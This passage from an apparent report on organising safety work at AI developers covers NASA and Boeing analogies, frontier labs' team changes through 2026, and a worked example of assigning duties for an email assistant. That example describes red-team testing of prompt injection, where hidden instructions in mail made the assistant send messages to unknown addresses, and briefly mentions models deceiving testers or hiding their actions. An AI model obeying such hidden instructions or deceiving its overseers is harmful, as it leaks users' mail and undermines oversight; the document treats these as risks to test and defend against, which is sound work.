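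According to Gomez and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assuring the board that they manage systemic risks adequately. The code does not specify whether that person should be an employee. Outsiders are more independent, but each one who sees the model's inner workings is another possible source of leaks. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor on the staff who brings in outside specialists and gives them limited access.

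### Columbia: reviewers who depend on the programme

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the accident as much to NASA's culture and structure as to the foam.

NASA's arrangement resembled what many companies mean by integration. Headquarters set safety policy and kept oversight, while programme managers were responsible for safety and organised it as they saw fit. Programmes paid NASA's field centres for safety staff, so a programme's budget affected how much safety work it could buy, and the experts' livelihoods depended on the programmes they reviewed. At Johnson Space Center, one division chief advised the shuttle's manager on safety and also ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters,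 which meant he was supposed to assess his own work independently.

Outsiders had warned NASA for 17 years that its safety staff lacked independence. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the presidential commission investigating the accident called for an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created a headquarters office within months, but its head did not have that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still relied on the programmes for money. Congress's auditors objected to this funding arrangement in 1990, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same problem in 2003.

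The headquarters office had a formal say because it signed each certificate of flight readiness, but the safety staff couldn't do detailed analyses of their own. They could approve the programme's analysis, or argue in a meeting where "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability". An AI company that gives its head of safety the authority to sign off but no testers or computing power would put her in the same position.

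Supporters of embedding can also cite the report. The engineers who assessed the foam strike during the flight had the right expertise and good leadership. But they had a "fuzzy" charter and little direct connection to the managers running the mission, who never authorised the pictures of the shuttle that might have revealed the damage. Their position was much like that of a distant safety office whose warnings are ignored. The Board also thought that the shuttle programme had effective safety practices on the "shop floor", but it criticised the people who were supposed to check the programme as a whole.

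The Board recommended an independent authority to own all technical requirements and decide every waiver. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Board member Stephen Turcotte, as Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The Board's main models were two US Navy safety programmes. One, for nuclear reactors, had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its engineers who own the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, rather than a separate office that only watches. For the email assistant, a central group would set the pass mark for hidden instructions and decide any exceptions, so the product manager could not lower the mark the night before launch. The email engineers would do the work of meeting it.

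The Board compared an organisation that had failed with three that it chose for their success, so the comparison can't establish that independence made the difference. It credits the Aerospace Corporation, which checks Air Force rockets before launch, with significantly reducing errors. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. The Navy could also write clear, achievable requirements for keeping water out of a submarine, which no AI developer can yet do for preventing a model from deceiving its testers. Giving a bad test an independent owner doesn't fix the test.

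Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and managers had come to see the strikes as a maintenance issue. This part of the analogy holds, because a developer with a long run of uneventful releases could easily reason the same way.

### The 737 MAX: reviewers employed by the manufacturer

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX more closely resembles the case of the embedded reviewer. Under a programme that Congress mandated, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some aircraft certification tasks to manufacturers. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives carry out these tasks for the FAA. Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

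In its preliminary findings, the House Transportation Committee (2020) identified production pressures that endangered safety and "inherent conflicts of interest" among these representatives. Its final report documents several cases in which representatives did not pass information to the FAA. In one case, according to the trade magazine Business Jet Traveler, a representative paid by Boeing raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not relay them to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design.

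This evidence supports separation, but the committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Those experts worked for a different organisation from the one they were reviewing, but this didn't help because their superiors gave way. The report, as quoted by Good Morning America, treats two crashes of a "compliant airplane" as clear evidence that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". Because the aircraft complied with the rules, reviewers with more independence might have approved it too. This is means–ends decoupling, which changing the reporting line does not fix.

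The inquiry was partly political, since staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the final report, according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). But neither the FAA nor Boeing defended the old arrangement outright. Shepardson (2020) reported for Reuters that the FAA was making significant changes to its oversight of delegated tasks, and that Boeing said it was committed to transparency. A larger limitation is that the inquiry covered one aircraft that crashed, so we can't tell from it how often delegated certification works.

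The analogy with AI companies is also imperfect, because a central safety team has less protection than the FAA. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft and Boeing can't abolish it, whereas a chief executive can reorganise a safety team at short notice. If FAA managers gave way to Boeing despite their legal powers, a head of safety who can't raise concerns with anyone above the chief executive will probably give way sooner.

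### Placing each function

Most practitioners seem to want a mixture of central and local work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* reports the views of 12 experts on whether companies should centralise the management of responsible AI. Half agreed or strongly agreed that they should, but 11 of the 12 described a mixture in their written answers. These are opinions, some of them from people who lead responsible AI at their own companies, and "a mixture" covers almost every arrangement a company could choose. More usefully, the organisers warn that a central team without clear decision rights will have responsibility but not the authority it needs. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues also propose a mixture for the multinational they studied, in which the centre sets minimum standards and provides shared tools, and local teams apply them. Nobody has yet tested whether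 a mixture works better than the alternatives.

The table below is for a developer with several products and at least one model near the limit of what AI can do. Stop authority is the recognised power to delay or block training, a test or a release. The head of safety reports to the chief executive, has her own testers and budget, and can go to the board without asking permission. The product manager should decide alone on small updates that meet the pass mark, or they will queue for the central team's approval. A company of 30 people will have to combine some of these posts, but it should still avoid letting anyone approve a launch on behalf of the person who sets her pay.

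| Function | Place | Reporting line | Holder of stop authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Central team | Head of safety | Head of safety, over further training and release |
| Safeguards | Product engineers build them; the central team sets the pass mark, decides exceptions and attacks the result | Builders to the engineering manager; attackers to the head of safety | Head of safety, if the product misses the pass mark |
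| Monitoring | One central system; product staff follow up their own alerts | System staff to the head of safety; product staff to the product manager | Analyst on duty, over an account or feature |
| Usage policy | Central policy team, with a named contact in each product team | Head of policy | Head of policy, over uses that the rules forbid |
| Incident response | Product engineers make repairs; a central lead runs serious cases and the later inquiry | Engineers to the engineering manager; the lead to the head of safety | Any engineer on duty can switch a feature off; in serious cases, only the lead can switch it back on |
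| Research | Central team, with short loans to product teams | Head of safety, from a budget that no product manager controls | The researcher in charge, over her own experiments |
| Final judgement on release | One named executive outside the product's management | Chief executive, with any overruled objection sent to the board | That executive; the board can also block the release |
| Internal audit | Outside both the safety and product teams | The board's audit committee | None of its own; it can ask the board to stop a release |

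## How frontier AI developers have divided safety work since 2023

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have tried most of the arrangements described so far. OpenAI has rearranged its safety staff most often, and publicly enough that outsiders can follow particular jobs from one team to the next.

A company's published documents and on-the-record statements are good evidence of who reports to whom, since its staff would notice a false claim, but they are weaker evidence of why the company made a change. Leaked memos and unnamed employees sometimes give a franker reason. Many of the other explanations are commentators' interpretations, including the common claim that a company closed a team because it had stopped caring about safety.

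### OpenAI's teams for near and distant dangers

In 2023 OpenAI split safety work roughly by how far off the danger was. Its Safety Systems team tried to prevent misuse of existing models and products, while its Superalignment team worked on future models far more intelligent than people, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. Its Preparedness team tracked catastrophic risks from the newest models. It covered cybersecurity, persuasion, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist.

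For the email assistant, Safety Systems would have dealt with hidden instructions. Preparedness would have tested whether the underlying model could break into a mail provider. Superalignment would have studied how to supervise a later assistant that could hide what it was doing. Superalignment's work is probably the hardest to defend inside a company. A team that studies models nobody has built yet has no launch to delay and no customers waiting for its results, so it depends almost entirely on the resources leadership chooses to give it.

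OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the company then dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that some of the remaining members had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

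Kokotajlo also estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He had resigned that April and was a critic of the company, so the figures are one outsider's estimate, though Goldman names eight of those who had left. He thought people were "individually giving up" rather than coordinating their departures. If he is right, OpenAI lost nearly half of this staff through individual departures that announcements about teams would not have covered.

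### The pledge of 20% of computing power

OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023 with a pledge of computing power, which researchers need for experiments on large models. The company offered a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that date, over the following four years. The Next Web describes the pledge as 20% of the company's computing power, but it did not include a fifth of whatever OpenAI bought later.

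Fortune reported that the team never got the computing power it was promised, as Obsolete notes. Whether OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024 depends partly on when the computing power was due. If the team was supposed to have its fifth from the first day, OpenAI fell short. If OpenAI could provide the total gradually over 48 months, the team was due only about a fifth of that total when it closed after ten months. Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing the total and what OpenAI counted towards it.

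A company making a similar pledge could avoid this argument by stating an amount for each quarter and naming who may draw on it. It should also say what happens to the pledge if the team closes. OpenAI tied its pledge to one team, and once that team closed, it was no longer obvious whose job it was to ask for the rest.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI closed two more teams over the next two years, and neither did the same work as Superalignment.

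OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, worked on policies to help the company and the wider world prepare for AGI. In October 2024, Brundage announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding the team. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that the team's economists moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that the other staff went to teams Brundage did not name. Brundage said he wanted to work with fewer constraints, and he objected to growing limits on what he could publish. Meyer suggests that losing the economists may have finally prompted him to leave, but Brundage's post did not say so. OpenAI offered him funding and early access to its models for his work outside the company, which is some evidence against a complete break.

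OpenAI's Mission Alignment team began in September 2024, when chief executive Sam Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead it. Its task was to promote the company's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam had left by August.

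Superalignment did technical research on controlling very capable models. Nothing in Platformer's description of Mission Alignment suggests that its seven members tested or trained anything, though The Next Web calls the team Superalignment's successor, presumably because of the name. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* confuses the order of the teams by listing AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment among the predecessors of Preparedness, which is older than Mission Alignment.

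These mistakes matter to anyone judging OpenAI by its record. The company closed a research group, a policy group and a small team concerned with the mission, but a list of these closures looks like repeated cuts to the same function. One can reasonably object to all three decisions, but an objector should be able to say which work stopped, and people outside the company mostly can't.

### Safety moves under research

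In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who had run OpenAI's Safety Systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving. His job included aligning models with their intended behaviour and testing them for dangerous abilities. In the same reorganisation, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. As the first section described, Mark Chen said the changes were meant to give safety work earlier influence on decisions and to address the difficulty of coordinating it as releases sped up.

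Critics worry about safety teams reporting to a research executive. OpenAI gave the job to Glaese, who had been running safety research and was already vice president of research and head of alignment, according to PYMNTS. Her background makes the change look less like a takeover by the product side, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. An executive who answers for both research and safety has to weigh a delay against her own research goals, and Glaese's successor may come from a different background.

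Speed also doesn't favour integration as clearly as Chen suggested. When releases come faster, a separate safety department may hear about each one too late. But the testers also have less time, and someone has to be able to say when it isn't enough. OpenAI staff had nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in 2024, according to sources cited by Meyer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut testing from months to days, and a spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions were not very fair. Nobody has published enough about the tests to show whether bringing safety closer to research has given the testers more time.

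### Who runs Preparedness

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, but this is disputed. The team's leadership and boundaries had been changing for two years, which helps explain the dispute.

| Period | Head of Preparedness | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry, until OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning | A separate team |
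| July 2024 to spring 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, with Tejal Patwardhan managing daily operations | A separate team at first; by April 2025 OpenAI said that several teams shared the work |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from its rival Anthropic | Scandinaro to lead work on severe risks, with changes "across our entire company" |
| Since the end of July 2026 | None that OpenAI has named; Scandinaro now works on AI that improves itself | Separate leads by subject, reporting to Saachi Jain |

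OpenAI offered $550,000 a year plus equity when it advertised for a new head in 2025, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. After hiring Scandinaro, Altman said he would "sleep better tonight". He plainly thought one person should lead the work, but the arrangement lasted about five months.

OpenAI denied disbanding its AI risk team. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". Both sides accept that the work is divided by subject. They disagree mainly about whether people who share a head of safety but not a team leader are still a team.

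Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company's technological advances required "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would integrate research, safety, security and model development more closely, according to CTech. OpenAI also called the change "streamlining", according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026), and it came as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI could have wanted both to bring safety closer to engineering and to have fewer managers.

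The Next Web objects that no single team now has the whole picture, and that people "inside the teams shipping the product" make the important judgements. The second claim goes further than OpenAI's statement. If the subject leads report to Jain, no product manager sets their pay, so the main weakness of embedding doesn't apply to them in its usual form. If the July arrangement still holds, their reporting line runs through Jain and Glaese, so their independence depends on an executive in research.

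The first objection seems stronger. Suppose a model is good at hacking and knows a fair amount of biology. The cyber and biology leads may each find the risk in their own area tolerable, even though someone could use the model both to break into a laboratory's ordering system and to work out what to order. Considering that combination would clearly be part of somebody's job on a single team with its own leader, but under the new arrangement it falls to Jain, who also oversees the rest of safety. OpenAI may well have a process for this, but it has not said so.

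OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees in October. David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, also resigned that autumn. Press reports gave Robinson various titles, and Kommersant wrongly called him head of the safety department, which was Jain's job. He criticized OpenAI's methods more than its reporting lines. He wrote that the company relied on "trial and error" when it needed layers of redundancy like those of a nuclear plant or a busy airport, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. None of the nine posts that OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists between 7 October and 9 November 2026 announces a change of teams in its title.

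### Anthropic moves engineers into safety projects

Anthropic's largest recent change was to move people who build models onto safety projects, whereas OpenAI had changed whom its safety staff report to. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first group came mostly from the teams that train Anthropic's models and keep them running for customers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard before training its next models.

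Lending engineers to safety work could change practice more than a new reporting line does, because the engineers spend their working hours on safety. If the engineers who make an email assistant fast spend two months building alarms for it, the company gets the alarms and the engineers learn where the assistant goes wrong. However, the figures are Anthropic's own, and they count people rather than results. It also isn't clear how long the moves will last or who will set these engineers' pay in the meantime. Anthropic planned to begin training its next model in January, when the teams that lent their engineers will presumably want them back.

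Anthropic also has standing safety teams. Leike, who joined from OpenAI, works on alignment research there. Anthropic described its Safeguards team in 2025 as bringing together people from policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. This central team therefore includes several skills that other companies keep in their product groups. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, is responsible for technical research, model evaluation and reducing the risks of advanced systems, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026). Another co-founder, Jack Clark, heads The Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's economic and social effects, its governance and the risks of its development.

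Kaplan's job at Anthropic combines research with judging the risks of that research, as Glaese's does at OpenAI, so the two have much the same conflict of interest. People rarely criticize Anthropic for this as they do OpenAI, perhaps because Anthropic never had a prominent separate arrangement to give up.

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, in February 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the new version gave up unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticisms with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying a model called Mythos. The list is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but it can't replace a rule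 that requires them to do so when they would rather not.

The new policy came with a published list of goals, some of them unusually easy to check. In February Anthropic set a goal of becoming, by 1 January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after a comparison between an automated attack system and bug bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic both set and judged the test, but a goal with a deadline and a stated comparison still gives outsiders more to question than a new department would. The goal doesn't name a person or team responsible for meeting it.

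Above Anthropic's chief executive is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, says that the trust can generally elect and remove directors who will make up a majority of the board. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters that go to shareholders generally. An employee who disagrees with Amodei about a release could therefore, in principle, appeal to directors whom neither Amodei nor the investors chose. But the trust's power is over who sits on the board, and replacing directors in the week before a launch would be slow.

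*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also begun to admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's. They work inside the company but presumably don't depend on its managers for promotion, so they would have some of an embedded specialist's knowledge without the usual pressure on their judgement. It is too early to know whether managers will speak as openly in front of them as in front of employees.

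Joe Benton, a former manager of Anthropic's Scalable Oversight team, also resigned in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that this was "not about one particular company". Safety staff have resigned in protest both from a company that keeps reorganising its teams and from one better known for stable teams, so a resignation alone is little evidence of which structure is better.

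### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The best-known changes at Google, Microsoft and Meta date from 2023 to 2025, and any of these companies may have reorganised since.

Google moved some safety teams closer to model development and others into a central department. In February 2024, Google DeepMind, the company's main AI developer, combined its existing safety teams and some new ones into an organisation for AI safety and alignment. In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the Responsible AI teams in the research division would join Google DeepMind to be closer to where the company builds its models. Other responsibility teams had already moved to the central Trust and Safety department, where Google was putting more money into testing. Formally, this is the kind of mixed arrangement most practitioners say they want.

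Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and Microsoft laid them off in March 2023, the journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported. An executive had told the team in 2022 that the work was moving into the product groups. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes rules for the whole company. Former members of the ethics and society team said their job had been to show product designers what those rules meant for a particular product. If so, the layoffs removed some of the people who made the rules usable. Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI.

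Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products, according to The Information. Meta said these staff would continue to support responsible development across the company. In May 2025 NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks in product changes. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. This suggests a further shift towards the product teams. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated ones. Under such a system, a product manager's description of the risk can determine whether anyone else reviews it.

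Elon Musk says that safety is everyone's job at xAI. In its 2025 risk management framework, the company said it intended to designate "risk owners" for particular dangers. This would be more useful than making everyone responsible, provided that xAI has since named these owners and they have the authority to stop work.

### Who decides under the published frameworks

Developers' frontier safety frameworks give a better idea of formal authority than team names do, because they usually say who approves a dangerous model.

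Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff examines the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides what to do. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group at the time, in a post that rotates yearly, and a spokesperson told Obsolete that she was in effect running all the governance work. The framework did not name the other members. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its members included Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. By September he had left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and OpenAI director, had become its chair.

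By October 2026 there was a third body. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three dismissed employees, addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, all of which, they wrote, had oversight responsibility for safety. Having three bodies gives an objector more places to go, but it may also let each body assume that another is dealing with the objection, which is an old complaint about the three lines of defence.

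Anthropic's policy names an individual, the responsible scaling officer. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post first, and Kaplan succeeded him in October 2024. Under the version of the policy in force then, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether safeguards were good enough for a model to go ahead. Outsiders therefore know who to ask about a decision afterwards. But the officer is far from independent, because he is a senior executive and a founder with a large stake in the company's success.

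As of February 2025, Google DeepMind's framework assigns the review of a risky model to one or more internal councils, including one for AGI safety and one for responsibility and safety. Councils are good at bringing in several kinds of expertise but worse at making clear who made the decision, which a baseline record should include for every release.

### The arrangements side by side

| Company and date of the latest change described | Who does the safety work | To whom they answer | Company's reason |
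|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Safety teams, with leads for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks | Head of safety, under a vice president of research and safety as of July | An earlier role in model and launch decisions; easier coordination |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Standing safety teams, plus more than 100 engineers from other work | Unclear for the engineers who moved | A higher standard before training the next models |
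| Google DeepMind, April 2024 | A safety and alignment organisation and former research teams; Google's Trust and Safety department does other testing | Google DeepMind's leadership; Trust and Safety for the rest | To be closer to where Google builds models |
| Microsoft, March 2023 | Product teams, under rules from a central office | Mostly product managers | Putting more of the work in product teams |
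| Meta, November 2023 | Mostly staff in the generative AI group | Probably that group's managers | Continued support for responsible AI across the company |
| xAI, 2026 | Everyone, according to Musk | Probably engineering managers | Separate safety teams have no power |

Readers could use this table to guess which companies' safety staff are most exposed to pressure from a product manager, but it doesn't show how often those staff changed a product. A title can also overstate a person's power. A former senior OpenAI employee told Obsolete that for a time Mądry was the only person in a safety role there with any power, although the company then had several safety teams with their own leaders. Another former employee could never tell, while working there, what OpenAI had promised on safety or who was carrying it out.

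Some of the most important decisions are not assigned to any team on an organization chart. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, explaining that it was "not a frontier model". That decision determined how much the public would learn about the model's risks, but the company's published structure does not show who made it or whether anyone in safety could have overruled them.

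## Assigning duties to engineering, product and policy teams

A company's own staff also learn little about their duties from an organisation chart. An engineer on the email assistant can see who her manager is, but not what she has to finish by Thursday. An announcement that safety is everyone's responsibility doesn't help her either. Managers can make that responsibility checkable by dividing it into duties and assigning each one to a person.

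### Why shared duties go undone

Suppose six people on the email team notice that the assistant sometimes obeys instructions hidden in messages. Fixing this would take one of them a weekend. Each would rather a colleague did it, but would do it herself if she were sure that nobody else would.

Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models this kind of situation as a game. Each player who acts loses c, and if at least one player acts, everyone gains v, which is larger than c. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke state the assumptions that the players learn of the task at the same moment and that one volunteer is enough. In the simplest version, the players can't coordinate, and c and v are the same for all of them.

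An engineer does better by doing nothing if a colleague is going to act, and by acting if nobody else will. According to *Let George Do It*, a later paper on the game, in the only equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, each person does nothing with some probability q. Someone who acts gets v − c for certain. Someone who does nothing gets v unless the other n − 1 people also do nothing, so her expected payoff is v(1 − q^(n−1)). People will leave their choice to chance only if the two payoffs are equal, so q^(n−1) = c/v. The chance that all n people do nothing is therefore (c/v)^(n/(n−1)).

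| Number of people | Chance that any one acts, if c/v = 0.1 | Chance that nobody acts, if c/v = 0.1 | Chance that nobody acts, if c/v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 25% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% | 35% |
| 6 | 37% | 6.3% | 44% |

Adding people makes it more likely that nobody does the job, because each person becomes less likely to do it and the extra people don't fully make up for that. An engineer's expected gain is v − c however many colleagues she has, the same as if she did the job herself.

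The last column may be more accurate for much safety work. The value v is what the engineer herself gains from the fix, and the mail at risk belongs to customers. For her, the burden of a lost weekend could easily equal half of v, or exceed v.

These percentages are only illustrations. Experiments have not confirmed the prediction that larger groups fail more often, although people do tend to hold back more in them. Real teams also talk, which resolves the dilemma as soon as one engineer writes "I'll take it" in the team's chat. The dilemma remains, even after a long conversation, if everyone only agrees that somebody should look into it.

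Naming an owner has the same effect as that message. The game also has equilibria in which one particular person acts and the rest do nothing. If the whole team knows that the fix is Joan's job, her colleagues will leave it to her, and she does best by acting as long as v is larger than c. If c is larger, naming her isn't enough. Her manager also has to lower c, for instance by giving her paid hours for the work, or make it unpleasant to miss the deadline.

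A single owner can also forget. If Joan overlooks one task in 20, 5% of tasks go undone, which is worse than the 3.2% for three uncoordinated volunteers when c/v is 0.1. She needs a deputy, and somebody has to notice when a deadline passes.

Giving everyone the duty to report faults can still make sense. Reporting takes minutes, so c is small, and at c/v = 0.01 the chance that none of six people acts is only 0.4%. Several people will also find more faults than one would. Repairing a known fault usually needs one person with time to do it.

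### What a duty has to state

"Engineering is responsible for preventing prompt injection" is not yet a duty that anyone can check. It needs six more details.

- **A named person, with a deputy.** Her manager must reassign the duty when she changes jobs.
- **An action she can finish.** Nobody can finish "preventing prompt injection", but an engineer can build a filter.
- **A deadline.** It should fall early enough for the company to act on the result before launch.
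- **Evidence of completion.** Someone else should be able to inspect it, so a record of test attempts is better than a ticked box.
- **Hours and a budget.** If her manager takes no other work away, the hours exist only on paper.
- **A person who decides what happens if she misses the deadline.** Otherwise the date passes and the release goes ahead.

Other fields already put such duties in writing. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Volume 2 Element 1 Leadership Governance and Culture* (2023), senior leaders receive their safety responsibilities in letters of delegation from the department's top civil servant or someone with equivalent authority. The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice one page summary* advises boards to require formal reports at least every quarter and to agree a tolerance for each measure they track. Agreeing the tolerance before seeing the results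 makes it harder to excuse a poor one.

Filling in these details for every small task would waste time the company is trying to save. The company could sensibly limit them to duties whose neglect could change a release decision and duties that someone must carry out during an incident.

### One release of the email assistant

In an imaginary release, the assistant can send email without asking its user first. Martin manages the product, Joan is an engineer, Petra works in policy, and Sam tests products for the central safety team.

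| Person and action | Deadline | Evidence | Time and money | Who decides after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin lists what the assistant can read and do, and when the user must confirm | 10 weeks before launch | The list | 8 hours | Head of product |
| Petra writes the usage rules and names the log that would reveal each breach | 8 weeks before launch | Rules with matching logs, which Joan has checked | 24 hours | Head of policy |
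| Joan builds a filter against hidden instructions | 4 weeks before launch | Working code and her own test results | 120 hours | Engineering manager |
| Sam attacks the assistant 3,000 times | 3 weeks before launch | A record of every attempt | 40 hours and $5,000 of computing power | Head of safety |
| Martin answers Sam's result by choosing to fix, restrict, delay or request an exception | 2 working days after the result | His written answer and the change that followed | 4 hours | Head of safety, who can hold the launch |
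| Joan sets alarms and practises switching off sending | 1 week before launch | The time she took in the drill | 24 hours | Engineering manager |
| Martin reads complaints and alerts every working day | First month after launch | A dated log of what he found and whom he told | 20 hours | Head of product |
| Petra decides whether the company must tell regulators about a leak | 24 hours after she hears of it | Her decision, with reasons | 10 hours in reserve and $10,000 for outside lawyers | Head of policy |

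The eight duties take 250 hours. Joan's two take 144 of those, or more than three and a half of the ten working weeks before launch. If her manager still expects ten weeks of feature work from her, she will probably do the safety work in the evenings or do it badly.

The head of safety has set the pass mark in advance at zero successes in Sam's 3,000 attacks. If one attack in 1,000 worked, the chance of seeing no successes in 3,000 independent attempts would be only about 5%. No successes in 300 attempts would give the same confidence only that the success rate was below about one in 100, so the evidence has to include the number of attempts. Even then, the result applies only to attacks like Sam's.

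Fifteen of Sam's attacks, or one in 200, succeed. In every case, the assistant sends mail to an address its user has never written to. Martin decides that the user must confirm the first message to any new address, and Joan builds this in four days. Petra notices that the advertising still promises an assistant that "never interrupts you", and Martin has it changed. Because Joan could have tuned her filter to the old attacks, Sam then runs 3,000 with new wording, and none succeeds. The executive responsible for the final judgement approves the release.

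Nine days after launch, an alarm goes off because one customer's assistant has sent 40 messages in a minute. An attacker has taken over the account of someone the customer had written to before, so the restriction on new addresses doesn't apply. The engineer on duty switches off sending within 11 minutes, and Martin writes to the affected customers that afternoon. European data-protection law generally allows 72 hours to notify a regulator, so Petra decides the same day that the company must do so. Joan looks for the cause, and Sam adds the attack to his tests.

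Everyone did what the table required, and customers still lost mail. The company would be wrong to blame Joan, but it can learn which attack the tests missed and how long the leak lasted.

### Where handovers fail

Petra's first draft contained the rule "Customers may not use the assistant to deceive people." Joan could not enforce it. The logs contained addresses and times but no text, because the policy team had promised customers that staff would not read their mail. A rule like this can look fine in a policy document but have no effect on the product. Petra and Joan added a limit of 50 new recipients a day, which software can check, and kept the broader rule for cases that recipients report. The limit will stop a spammer but not a patient fraudster, and the rules should come with a note about this gap.

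A test result can also reach a manager who has no duty to act on it. This happened in the baseline example, where the central specialist reported a finding and a filter was added three weeks after launch. If Sam's job had ended with a report, he would have met his deadline and the company could have recorded the testing as complete, even if nobody acted on the result. Martin's duty to answer within two days is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the launch stays on hold until he answers. If the company treated silence as consent, Martin could accept a serious risk without reading the result.

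Some risks fall between two specialist teams. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Code of Practice* describes this problem for safety and cyber security. The two teams often sit in different parts of an organisation, and their risks may be considered together only by managers too senior to deal with the technical detail. For example, an instruction hidden in an email is a security attack that changes how a model behaves, so the security team and the model's safety testers could each assume the other is responsible for it. Someone below the chief executive should be responsible for the combined risk.

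Nobody seems to have counted how often each of these failures happens at AI companies. A simple precaution against several of them is for the sender to keep the duty until the receiver accepts it in writing. In the baseline, an engineer told her manager about confidential mail, and he later changed jobs. With this precaution, she would have remained responsible for the finding, and it would still have been on somebody's list.

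### What laws and standards require

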